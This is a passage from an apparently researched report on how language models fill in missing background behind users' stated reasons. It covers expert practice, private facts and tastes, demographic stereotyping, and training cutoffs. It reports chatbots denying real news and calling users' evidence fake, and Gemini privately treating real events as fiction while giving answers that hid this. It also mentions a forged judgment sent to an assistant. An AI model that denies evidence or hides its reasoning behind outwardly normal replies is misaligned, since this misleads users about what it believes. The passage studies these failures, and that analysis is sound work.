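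3. **Vary the wording and the direction.** Ask what hide glue is like to take apart, then which glue suits a joint that must come apart. Use trade terms in one version and plain words in another. Include some false statements for the model to judge. In an older experiment, *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023), GPT-4's ability to identify false statements fell by 21% when the statements were of an unusual kind.
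4. **Ask for the whole set.** "Which glues could a restorer take apart later?" tests coverage.
5. **Add new cases.** Each should require a decision that the explanation doesn't mention.
6. **Have an expert mark the answers.** The expert should write down the correct answers first, so that a fluent reply doesn't influence them. The four groups from AA-Omniscience work well here, because they separate a wrong answer from an admission of ignorance.

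If the model answers every version correctly, the builder can reasonably rely on its knowledge of that premise. If it answers only some correctly, it is safer to supply the premise in the context. A few correct answers are weak evidence, because a model that is right 80% of the time would still answer all ten of ten independent questions correctly about 11% of the time, and reworded versions of one question aren't fully independent.

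Unpublished practice needs a slightly different check. The builder already knows that the model can't have learned one workshop's glue mixture from text, but not how the model answers without that knowledge. To find out, the builder can, for example, ask for the mixture at several named workshops that have never published theirs. If the model gives the same proportions each time, it is probably repeating a general recipe. Any match with the restorer's own mixture is then luck, and the model may get the next question about her workshop wrong.

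### Why a correct definition is not enough

A model may correctly define a reversible glue as one that a restorer can undo without damaging the wood. Many texts contain similar definitions, so the model can repeat one without being able to act on it. Similarly, the learner in the stacking example couldn't use the word "lighter" until it could work out weights.

The assistant has to do more than define the term to apply the restorer's reason to other glues. If the supplier offers fish glue, white wood glue and epoxy instead of hide glue, the assistant has to know that fish glue softens in water and that the other two are hard to undo cleanly. It also has to give these facts more weight than strength, which is what most glue buyers want.

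The model also has to recognise when the reason for using reversible glue doesn't apply. The strongest glue is fine for a packing crate, because nobody will take the crate apart with care. Most violin tops have a seam down the middle that should never open, so a restorer may use the same hide glue there but mix it stronger. A model that has learned only "restorers use reversible glue" could be too cautious with the crate and make the glue for the seam too thin.

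Research on rare knowledge has mostly tested whether models remember facts. *CoLoTa* (2025) describes itself as the first dataset to test commonsense reasoning about rare subjects. Until there is more evidence of this kind, the new cases in step 5 are the best guide to whether a model can apply an expert's reason to situations the expert hasn't discussed. The expert should mark the model's reasoning as well as its choice. A model might correctly pick fish glue, but only because it was the cheapest on the list, and would then choose wrongly if the prices changed.

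## Private circumstances and personal tastes

An expert can check a model's answers about glue because glue behaves the same way for everyone. When a premise is about one person's life or tastes, only that person can say whether the model has it right. Premises labeled "private fact" and "personal taste" are both of this kind, but a system can do much more with a private fact than with a personal taste.

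### What one sentence can supply

A private fact can be stated in full. Once the commuter has told the assistant that she lives on a steep lane no plough reaches, the assistant can use its pretrained knowledge of hills and ice to work out that a grocery van may not get up the lane either, and that a taxi should wait at the bottom.

A model can give a user bad advice because it lacks a private fact about them. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) notes that the same advice can be safe for one user and dangerous for another, so it scored answers twice, first in isolation and then against a profile of what the user had revealed. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found a gap between safety scores that account for the user's circumstances and scores that don't. It then added one, three or five personal facts to each prompt, stopping at five because the researchers assumed that most non-experts wouldn't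 volunteer more in an opening question.

People can also state a taste in one sentence, but that sentence may cover only the case it mentions. If someone dislikes coriander, knowledge about herbs won't show whether they like parsley. A person's reason for a taste sometimes applies to other cases, as with the invented RealPref user who liked unusual things because she valued originality. But if the only reason is "I just don't like it", a model that supplies a further premise has made it up.

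Many reasons combine private circumstances with personal tastes. Alice's wish to see snow is a taste, but never having seen any is a circumstance. Once she has seen snow, she may prefer to sleep.

### How much tastes differ

Research on aesthetic judgement gives some idea of how far one person's taste departs from the average. It treats a rating as a sum of parts:

rating = general appeal of the thing + generosity of the rater + this rater's particular liking for this thing + noise

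*A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* calls the first three parts the stimulus, the participant and their interaction. The interaction is what people usually mean by taste, and averaging over many raters removes it. According to *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, studies commonly find that such individual differences explain at least half the variance in aesthetic judgements.

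To check whether these differences are noise, researchers ask the same people again. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how dominant faces looked correlated at 0.62 with their own earlier ratings, but at only 0.37 with other people's. This shows that disagreements between people can be stable, although the ratings were of dominance, not liking.

An average can be very reliable and still be a poor guide to one person. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports how closely people agreed when they rated the beauty of images. The average ratings of two random halves of the group correlated at 0.976, but the ratings of two individuals correlated at only about 0.40. About 5% of the raters had an average correlation with the others below 0.2, and for a few it was negative.

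### Filling the gap with a typical person

A model that knows nothing about a person will probably assume whatever is most common in its training data. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that later training makes this worse. Developers often train a reward model, a learned function that scores outcomes by how well they meet a person's goal, on many people's choices. If 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats, a language model trained on the combined scores will be direct with everyone.

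Gârbacea adds that one person can be in the minority on several traits at once. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on each of three independent traits. About 22% are in the majority on all three, so most people differ from the "average user" in at least one way, and about 6% differ in all three.

Models may assume that a person has the usual preference even when they have evidence about that person. In *CUPID* (2025), models received records of earlier sessions with a user and had to infer which preference applied to a new request. No model scored above 60% F1, and most scored below 50%. Their errors included inferring a preference that common sense would suggest for the request and inferring one without clear evidence.

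### Filling the gap with a typical member of a group

A system that knows someone's age, education and job can assume they are like a typical member of that group, rather than a typical person. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, measured this effect with 1,000 anonymous profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of what people believe and value. Seven models answered 55 of the survey's multiple-choice questions, such as how important friends are, or whether competition is good or harmful. They answered once without information about the respondent and once with the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, socio-economic status and immigration status.

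The researchers calculated the correlation between a model's 55 answers and the respondent's own, then averaged it over all respondents. The profile raised this average by 0.03 to 0.27 for five of the seven models and lowered it slightly for the two smallest. A rise of 0.27 in correlation doesn't mean that the model got 27% more answers right.

To measure the loss of individual differences, Zhong and colleagues defined each demographic group's centre as its median answer to each question. They counted how often the model's answers for a person were closer to this centre than the person's own answers were. When they replaced the model's answers with those of another real group member, this happened about 50% of the time. With profiles, the rate was between 55% and 83% for the five models that had improved. They also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, and for these five models the pull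 towards the real groups was stronger than chance on all six attributes.

In a third condition, the models received a conversation about careers or investments instead of the profile. GPT-5 had played the user, working from the same profile. These are the results for four of the models, with the two topics averaged:

| Model | Correlation: no information | Correlation: profile | Correlation: conversation | Closer to group centre: profile | Closer to group centre: conversation |
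|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that demographic profiles produce stereotyping instead of personalisation, and that conversations preserve more of the individual. But the high rates on the second measure reflect both how the models use a profile and how little it reveals about a person. If a model has only six demographic facts, its best guess will lie near the group's centre. A model that knew the groups perfectly could answer with the exact centre every time, and would score close to 100%.

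The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. When GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were given conversations, their answers moved away from the group's centre but matched the respondents less well than when the models had no information. This isn't surprising, because GPT-5 had invented everything in the conversations that went beyond the profile. The researchers also tried 80 real conversations, and the answers of three of the four models moved significantly away from the group centres. That check measured distance from the centres, so it doesn't show that the answers came closer to what those people thought.

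### Guessing the group from a person's tastes

The profiles in that study were correct, but a model may also guess a person's group, and it can do so from the same tastes that make them unusual. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, a user introduced themselves and then made six requests about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some requests mentioned neutral things such as bread, while others mentioned things that people stereotypically associate with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people or beer with men.

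The researchers tested three small open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict which group the model had placed the user in. When users showed stereotypically Asian interests but gave no other information about themselves, the probe for Gemma 2 9B predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones.

When users asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user with such interests asked Llama 3.1 8B for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

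In another condition, users stated their group at the start and then mentioned interests associated with a different group. The statement reduced the effect of the stereotypes but didn't always outweigh it. For white users, non-binary users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated group in 24% to 39%. Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

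The effect on the models' answers was smaller. When users asked for advice or stories, only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often, and only for gender. The increase was between 8% and 26% of answers. A probe shows that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it, so the answers are the better guide to what users would experience. The models are also small and no longer recent, and the stereotypes were largely American.

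Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected the clash by steering the models' internal activity towards the group the user had stated. This worked poorly for users who had not stated a group. When they steered the models towards "no information", the answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

A model's assumption about a user's gender can affect how it reads a goal explanation. Suppose a man whose hobby is designing clothes asks an assistant to "find me an evening class, because I want to meet people who share my hobby". If the model takes him for a woman, it may suggest a women's sewing circle. A request like this one, whose answer depends on the user's gender, is a better test for the mistake than asking the model for the user's gender, which is unlikely to reveal it.

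### Whether an inferred reason is the person's own

In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) used a model's guesses to explain uncommon choices. They started from datasets in which people had compared two answers to a prompt. For each answer, including the rejected one, a model described in one sentence a user who would prefer it. For a question about taking brownies to a cake sale, most people preferred a simple answer, but a practical person might want the rejected one because it also covered packaging.

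The researchers then gave GPT-4o the description and both answers, and asked which answer such a user would prefer. GPT-4o picked the intended answer 91% of the time when Llama 3.1 405B wrote the descriptions. Three doctoral students rated a sample and found the descriptions for rejected answers about as plausible as those for chosen answers, but expected them to fit fewer people. So there can be a sensible reason for a choice that most people wouldn't make.

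However, the 91% shows only that the reasons would explain the choices, because no one asked the people who made those choices. Balepur and colleagues point out that there is no single correct description to check against, since many could explain the same choice. Someone who asks what to eat tonight and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak" might want a vegetarian option, or might like the enthusiasm or the brevity. A model that infers a preference for vegetarian food may stop suggesting meat to someone who only liked the enthusiasm.

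*Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test: whether a model can reconstruct what a person did from the situation and a proposed reason. In the paper's example, a person orders orange juice at a café. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order but would fit water even better, whereas "I like orange juice" explains the particular choice. The researchers kept the reasons that did best and used them to help a model predict what people would say next. These predictions beat those based on unselected reasons in 54.7% of comparisons, excluding ties.

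That is a modest gain, and Zhu and colleagues caution that passing the test doesn't show that a reason was the person's real one. The better explanation in their example also only states a taste. It lets us predict that the person will order orange juice again tomorrow, but not whether they would accept apple juice if the café ran out.

To find out whether an inferred reason is the person's own, researchers need to compare it with what the person says, although people don't always know why they chose something. In *PersonaFactor*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested their method on ThoughtTrace, a dataset for inferring the reasons behind users' choices from their conversations, and report that it recovered most of the reasons. That is encouraging, but the reasons it missed may be the unusual ones.

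Invented reasons can be useful in training even if no real user holds them. Balepur and colleagues trained one small model on answers paired with the inferred descriptions and another on the answers alone. Eight students wrote 144 descriptions of users' needs and rated how well both models adapted to them. The model trained with descriptions did clearly better on one set of questions and slightly better on the other. Its advantage was larger for uncommon needs than for common ones, according to a model acting as judge. So training on inferred reasons can help a model follow an unusual reason that a user states, but it can't reveal reasons that users haven't stated.

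### When an average is good enough

Group averages predict better than no information does. In the survey experiment, most models matched respondents more closely when they had a profile, and the profile required no extra effort from the respondents. Someone who asks for a lunch suggestion in an unfamiliar city probably doesn't want to answer ten questions about their tastes first. If the suggestion is easy to refuse, a guess based on what most people like is a sensible start.

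The choice of attributes matters too. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which predictions became significantly worse when models had only age, gender, race and political ideology. Three well-chosen attributes worked as well as the usual demographic ones plus 16 random others.

An average is less suitable when a system makes the same decision repeatedly. Suppose 100 employees each tell an assistant to "keep my Friday afternoons free, because it's the end of the week". Ninety want to go home early, and the other ten want to work without interruptions. The office has shared desks, so every Friday the assistant must decide whether to give up each person's desk at noon. It assumes everyone wants to go home early and gives up all 100 desks, so the same ten people lose desks they need every week.

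Over 50 Fridays the assistant makes 5,000 decisions and gets 4,500 right, so its accuracy is 90%. All 500 mistakes affect the same ten people, who lose their desks every week. If the mistakes were spread randomly across employees, accuracy would still be 90%, but each employee would experience only about five a year.

Now suppose eight of the ten work in the accounts department, which has 12 employees. An assistant that knows this can keep the desks of everyone in accounts and give up the rest. It is now right for 94 people but wrong every week for six. Four of the six work in accounts and want to go home early. The assistant used to handle their desks correctly, but now it keeps desks they don't need. The other two work elsewhere and still lose their desks every Friday.

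## Reasons that rest on events after the training cutoff

Courts usually publish their rulings, whereas a person's taste may never appear in any text. Anyone could look up the ruling that led the manager to choose supplier B. The model lacks it only because its developer stopped collecting training data before the court ruled. A builder cannot reliably tell whether the model knows about an event by comparing the event's date with the training cutoff, because the cutoff does not sharply divide what the model knows from what it does not.

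### What a stated cutoff means

Developers publish cutoffs for many of their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and in November 2026 Anthropic's *Models overview* listed June 2026 for the company's four latest models.

A model usually knows less about the last months before its cutoff than about earlier years, because people go on writing about an event long after it happens. A ruling from two weeks before the cutoff may appear in only a few news items, while one from three years earlier also appears in commentaries, textbooks and later judgments. The recent ruling is therefore rare in the training data, and models learn rare facts poorly.

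For this reason some developers give two dates. Brave's *API glossary* distinguishes the training data cutoff, which covers all the data, from the reliable knowledge cutoff, up to which the model's knowledge is most complete. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the training data for Claude Haiku 4.5 run to July 2025, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists Haiku 4.5's knowledge cutoff as February 2025. For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. Its training data must still cover June 2026 less fully than 2024, since most commentary on that month's events appeared later.

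Training also has several stages, and the data for each can end at a different date. A developer may first train a model on a huge collection of web pages, then on a smaller selection of better text, and finally on example conversations.

A model's knowledge becomes more out of date the longer it stays in use. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and says it won't retire the model before 1 September 2027, so some customers may be using it at least 14 months after its cutoff. When Fable 5.1 was released, the company's comparison table still included Haiku 4.5, a year and a half after that model's listed knowledge cutoff.

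### Finding the effective cutoff

A builder can estimate where a model's knowledge really ends by asking it about dated events. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) uses 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week. A language model drafted about 8,400 candidates from news stories, and the researchers kept those that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. One question was who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

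The researchers told each model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on how well it matched a reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions.

The next step is to put the scores in date order and look for a sudden drop. Pęzik and colleagues used an algorithm called PELT, which divides a series into segments and chooses the division with the lowest total cost. A common cost for finding changes in an average is:

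total cost = sum of squared distances of the scores from their segment's average + β × number of splits

The penalty β stops the algorithm from splitting the series at every small fluctuation. For example, suppose β is 2 and the scores, which are invented, are 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0. Without a split, the average is 1 and the squared distances from it add up to 6. With a split in the middle, the averages are 1.75 and 0.25, and the squared distances add up to 1.5, or 3.5 with the penalty. Any further split would add more in penalties than it removed in squared distances, so the algorithm reports one drop, after the fourth question.

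These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Detected drops | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 | 77% |
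| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

All five models gave a cutoff date earlier than their developer's, and GPT-OSS-120B's was almost three years earlier. Asking a model for its cutoff is therefore a poor way to find it. The developer's date can also mislead, since GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell ten months before the date its developer gave.

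Among models with a detected drop, refusal rates after the last drop ranged from 13% to 99%. Gemma 3 4B attempted 87% of the questions about events that were probably missing from its training data, and its average score for that period was 0.14 out of 2. The periods differ from model to model, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but differences in the questions alone can hardly explain such a wide range. Gemini 2.5 Flash would probably decline a direct question about last month's ruling, while Gemma would probably invent an answer. A model with a high refusal rate may still know about later events, because developers may train it to decline questions about events after a declared date even if its training data extend past that date.

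Sonnet 4's average score fell in two steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs correspond to stages of training. That may be right for some models, but in their results, eleven models from nine developers had their first drop in the second half of February 2023. So many companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same fortnight. The developers may have relied on the same web collections, or the questions may have become harder at that point.

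More direct evidence that training stages matter comes from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), which estimated the cutoff from grammar. The researchers gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 2019 there", and checked whether it was more likely to continue with "was" or with "is" or "will". The model's implied present is the first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely. For 13 models that had only been pretrained, this year was within about ten months of the known cutoff on average. For the small open model OLMo2-1B, it was 2021 after the first stage of pretraining and 2023 after the second. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

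Neither method gives the cutoff for a particular field. The Independent and the Daily Mail, two British news outlets, supplied just over half of the LLMLagBench questions. Rulings on supply contracts get far less coverage than shootings and tennis matches, so a model's knowledge of them probably thins out earlier. A procurement department could write a few questions about rulings in its field from each month of the past three years and see when the model's accuracy drops.

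### Three errors about one ruling

Suppose supplier A's contract promises compensation for late deliveries. An older ruling, which the model learned about in training, held that this clause was enforceable, but last month a higher court found the clause's wording invalid. Supplier B words the clause differently, so its customers are still protected, and the manager tells the assistant to choose B. A week later, supplier C offers a lower price on a contract with the same wording as A's.

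An assistant that doesn't know about the new ruling may take "last month's ruling" to mean the old one. It orders from B because the manager said so, then recommends C, whose clause it thinks is enforceable.

If the manager explains what the court decided, an assistant that rejects news from after its training cutoff replies that the court made no such ruling and that the manager may have seen a false report. It may hold back the order from B until someone "corrects" the instruction.

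An assistant can also acknowledge the news but still reason as if it hadn't happened. For example, it summarizes the new ruling accurately and orders from B, but when it compares costs, it still subtracts from C's offer the compensation that the company would expect for late deliveries.

Telling the assistant about the ruling helps if it simply didn't know, but not if it denies the ruling. Accepting the ruling only in words is the hardest of the three failures to notice, because the assistant's summary would satisfy the manager and the mistake is in a spreadsheet.

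Pęzik and colleagues found a real case of ignorance when they asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The European Union had set that level as its limit in February 2024, after the model's detected cutoff. The model used older, less protective American thresholds, and its answer did not mention that its information might be out of date. This was only one informal test, but it resembles the supplier case because nobody asked about a recent event.

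### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, United States forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) quotes ChatGPT as answering, "That didn’t happen." ChatGPT also said that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Perplexity, a search service built on language models, answered that credible reporting did not support the question's premise, that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

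Some users tried to correct ChatGPT by showing it screenshots of the news. Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) reports complaints on internet forums that ChatGPT had called the screenshots fake. Accounts differ on how long the denials lasted. Levante-EMV describes them continuing for most of the day, while Marcus found the problem apparently fixed when he tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after learning of Wired's query.

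Wired attributed the errors to the training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University instead blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. When it put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Both explanations are partly right, because the news came after the model's training data ended and the model didn't search for it. But neither explains why ChatGPT denied the news, since it could have replied that it couldn't confirm it.

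This anecdotal evidence shows that widely used products can deny a real event. Several people saw denials, and the quoted answers leave little doubt about what ChatGPT and Perplexity wrote. But nobody counted how often they gave such answers, so the case doesn't show that denials are typical.

Perplexity's answer indicated that its information ended in late 2025, too early to include a raid in January. It still treated the lack of any record as evidence that there had been no raid.

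How sound that inference is depends on when the event happened and how widely it was reported. Suppose the manager's word makes an assistant 90% confident that there was a ruling, and the assistant would have had an 80% chance of learning about the ruling if it had come before the cutoff. Finding no trace of it should then lower the assistant's confidence to 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1), or about 64%. For an event as widely reported as the capture of a president, the chance of learning about it would be more like 99%, and the assistant's confidence should fall to about 8%. If the event came after the cutoff, the assistant would have no trace of it whether or not it happened, so its confidence should stay at 90%.

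A model that wrongly assumes today's date is close to its cutoff will therefore deny the most famous events most confidently. To judge the manager's claim correctly, it needs to know both its cutoff and today's date.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had early access, reported that the model kept disputing that the year was 2025. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it responded that he had faked them with generative AI and cited small details in the images as proof. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. After he turned it on, the model looked up the news and acknowledged that he had been right. He thought he might have had an earlier version with an outdated system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation.

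Other users described errors that were less visible in the model's replies. One, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue, then read the summary of its reasoning. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the model took that date to be in the future, treated the newsletter as fiction, and doubted that GPT-5 existed. It then returned ordinary editing suggestions that gave no hint it had treated her reporting as fiction.

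In February 2026, another user found the same pattern with search turned on. Gemini correctly named the head of the US Department of War when asked, but its reasoning had described the search results as satire or an alternate reality. The user said Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer but spent a lot of time constructing hypothetical scenarios.

Karpathy's case was open denial. The later cases are closer to verbal acceptance, because the models gave usable answers while reasoning as if the present were make-believe. A procurement assistant that did this with last month's ruling might place the right order but treat the task as an exercise and take less care with real money.

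These reports come from people who noticed something odd and posted about it, so they don't show how common the behaviour was. The summaries may also not match what the model computed. Some users guessed that Google had trained Gemini so heavily on tests that it mistook unfamiliar situations for tests as well.

### A date the model can repeat but doesn't use

Van Adrichem and colleagues come closest to measuring acceptance in words. They put a sentence such as "The current year is 2041" in the system prompt, then compared the model's answer when asked the year to the year implied by its verb tenses. They repeated this for every year from 1900 to 2250.

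After further training on conversations with a year in the system prompt, OLMo2-1B stated the target year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but its tenses matched that year in only 1.7%. The tenses implied a year between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the year in the prompt. Larger models also showed a gap. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the right year, but its tenses matched in 53.3% of cases, the best result among nine other recent models.

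The two kinds of "current year" seem to come from different parts of training. The model learns the link between years and tenses from pretraining text, and learns to state the current year later, from example conversations. When the researchers edited a model's weights to change one, the other hardly changed.

The 1.7% exaggerates the problem for developers, because most of the target years were decades or centuries away and a deployed model has to move its present forward by only a year or two. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, OLMo2-1B's tenses also implied 2029. All the models were fairly small, and choosing between "was" and "will" differs from reasoning about a contract. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a model's ability to repeat today's date doesn't show that it reasons from that date.

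### Instructions about dates

The most common remedy is to put the date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that Llama 3 does this, and their experiment suggests that training on such prompts helps. Without this training, OLMo2-1B stated the year it had been given in only 50.7% of cases. A date alone may not be enough, since the reports about Gemini 3 show that the model can treat the date itself as part of a fiction.

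Anthropic publishes the system prompt that Fable 5.1 uses on claude.ai and in the Claude apps, but a company that builds its own procurement assistant has to write its own instructions. Those instructions could give today's date and the model's cutoff, using the earlier date if the developer publishes two. They could also explain that the model may be in use long after its cutoff, that later dates in documents are normal, and that having no record of a later event is not evidence that it didn't happen.

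The instructions shouldn't tell the assistant to believe every report of a recent event. The assistant can act on the manager's account of the ruling, but it should look up a claim from someone who would gain if it believed the claim. For example, Supplier C might email it a forged judgment that declares the disputed clause valid again.

If the assistant accepts a ruling only in words, the builder needs to give it a more specific instruction. "A new ruling applies" leaves the assistant to work out which of its old conclusions no longer hold. "Courts no longer enforce this wording, so count late-delivery compensation under it as zero" tells the assistant what to change, and it also covers C's offer. The builder can test the instruction by giving the assistant that offer and looking at the cost comparison, rather than asking it to summarise the ruling.

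## Whether the model can tell that background is missing

The manager's message about supplier B contained a hint that the model's knowledge might be out of date: the words "last month". Many explanations contain no such hint. If a model could reliably tell when it lacked the background for an explanation, a builder could have it stop there and ask, as CORGI did when a proof failed. Three abilities are easy to confuse here:

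- **Knowing whether it can answer a question.** Someone asks which glues soften in water, and the model has to judge whether its answer will be right.
- **Recognising an unfamiliar name or term.** The model has to register that it has learned nothing about a certain violin maker.
- **Noticing that an explanation relies on something it lacks.** Nobody asks the assistant about Mira. It has to work out that the decision about Wednesday depends on a fact about her visit, and that it doesn't have the fact.

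Goal explanations mostly require a model to notice a missing premise, an ability researchers have studied much less than answering questions and recognising names. The closest evidence comes from questions and tasks with a piece of information removed.

*AwarenessBench* (2026) tests whether models know what they can answer. Li, Xu and colleagues gave 18 models hard exam questions, then asked each model whether it thought it knew how to solve the problem. A model scored a point if it answered correctly and said yes, or answered wrongly and said no. Most of the models scored well below human volunteers on the group of self-awareness tests that includes this one. On this test, a model that gets nearly every question wrong can still score well by always saying no.

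A model may report more confidence in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four open families to rate their confidence in their answers. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher rating only about 28% to 36% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Confidence was highest on questions about plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The strongest commercial models may do better, but a builder would have to check this before using their ratings.

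### Gaps that show in the wording and gaps that don't

A gap in the model's background knowledge is visible if the wording contains a sign of it, such as a name that wasn't in its training data or a date after its training cutoff. The gap is hidden if every word is familiar and the sentence makes sense without the missing premise.

Suppose the manager of a small theatre tells a scheduling assistant to "close the upstairs bar on Friday, because it's a quiet night". Staff at this theatre use "quiet night" for performances with softer sound, for people who find noise distressing, and the bar closes because it is loud. These performances usually sell out and need extra ushers. The usual meaning of "quiet night" is that few people have bought tickets, in which case the bar would lose money. If an usher asks for Friday off, an assistant that has assumed the usual meaning will agree and leave the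 theatre short of staff.

A model can also fail to detect that background is missing when a practice has changed since its training. For example, an applicant tells a model to "post the application today, because the deadline is Friday". The model learned in training that this office goes by the postmark, but the office now goes by the day the application arrives. If the applicant then finds a mistake and asks whether posting a corrected version on Friday would be soon enough, the model will wrongly say yes.

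The labels from the earlier procedure don't show whether the model can notice a gap. The commuter's steep lane and Mira's visit are both private facts, but "because I have to be at work on time" gives no hint of a lane, while "Mira" is a name the model can't identify. Small changes in wording also matter. If the manager had written "because of the ruling" without "last month", the gap in the supplier example would have been hidden.

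A visible gap can also draw attention to the wrong premise. The unfamiliar name "Mira" stands out, but nothing in the sentence shows that it leaves out whether the speaker wants to see or avoid her.

### Why a hidden gap gives no signal

The argument takes five steps:

1. A model's response depends on its weights and its context, plus some randomness in the choice of words.
2. Two theatres use the same model, and their managers send it the same message in the same context. At the Alma, "quiet night" means that few people have bought tickets. At the Rex, it means a performance with softer sound.
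3. The model therefore has the same probability, r, of asking what the phrase means at both theatres.
4. At the Alma, the model should just close the bar, so asking is a mistake. At the Rex, not asking is a mistake.
5. The model makes a mistake with probability r at the Alma and 1 − r at the Rex. These add up to 1, so if it is right more than half the time at one theatre, it is wrong more than half the time at the other.

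Mason and Anand prove a general version. They call a model honest, within a margin ε, if it gives the correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε when there is one, and abstains with probability at least 1 − ε when there isn't. Suppose the same question has an answer in one possible world but not in another. To be honest in both worlds, a model that sees only the question would have to answer and abstain with probabilities that add up to at least 2(1 − ε). This is impossible when ε is below 0.5, because the sum would be more than 1.

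Their example is a question about what a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto concluded, where the study may or may not exist. The proof assumes that the model is the same in both worlds. This is doubtful for a published study, because if it existed, the training data might have included it, and the model's weights would then be different. The assumption is safer for the theatres, because neither theatre's jargon is in the training data. It also holds for the postal deadline if the office changed its rule after the training cutoff.

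The argument shows that the model can't tell the theatres apart, but it could still ask both managers what they mean. Training data contain plenty of evidence that workplaces give private meanings to ordinary words, and a model could ask whenever a wrong guess would cause serious problems. If one theatre in 20 uses the phrase in its own way, the model would find it by asking all 20 managers, but 19 of the questions would be unnecessary. This caution is general, so the model would also ask at a theatre where no background was missing.

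Real contexts are also seldom identical. If the assistant can see that Friday has sold out, the usual meaning of "quiet night" no longer fits, and a model that compares the two can notice that background is missing. In the earlier formula, the total probability of hearing this explanation drops. With the message alone, the total is ordinary, because theatre managers often close bars when few people are coming.

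User feedback may not teach a model to make that comparison. Mason and Anand's second result concerns models that can look things up and so could, in principle, tell the two worlds apart. They show that training can't teach a model to do so if it's impractical for the people who rate its answers to check them, because a true answer and a plausible invention then earn the same reward. For example, the theatre manager sees that the bar is closed and is satisfied, whichever meaning the assistant assumed.

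*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes questions whose correct answers had changed since the models' training cutoffs. On these questions, models that were more accurate in general tended to abstain less. This is only a correlation, but it agrees with the argument, because it makes sense if a model with more detailed knowledge of the old situation has no sign that the situation has changed.

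### Recognition inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of missing knowledge in a model's internal activity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* with two small open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each active on only a few inputs.

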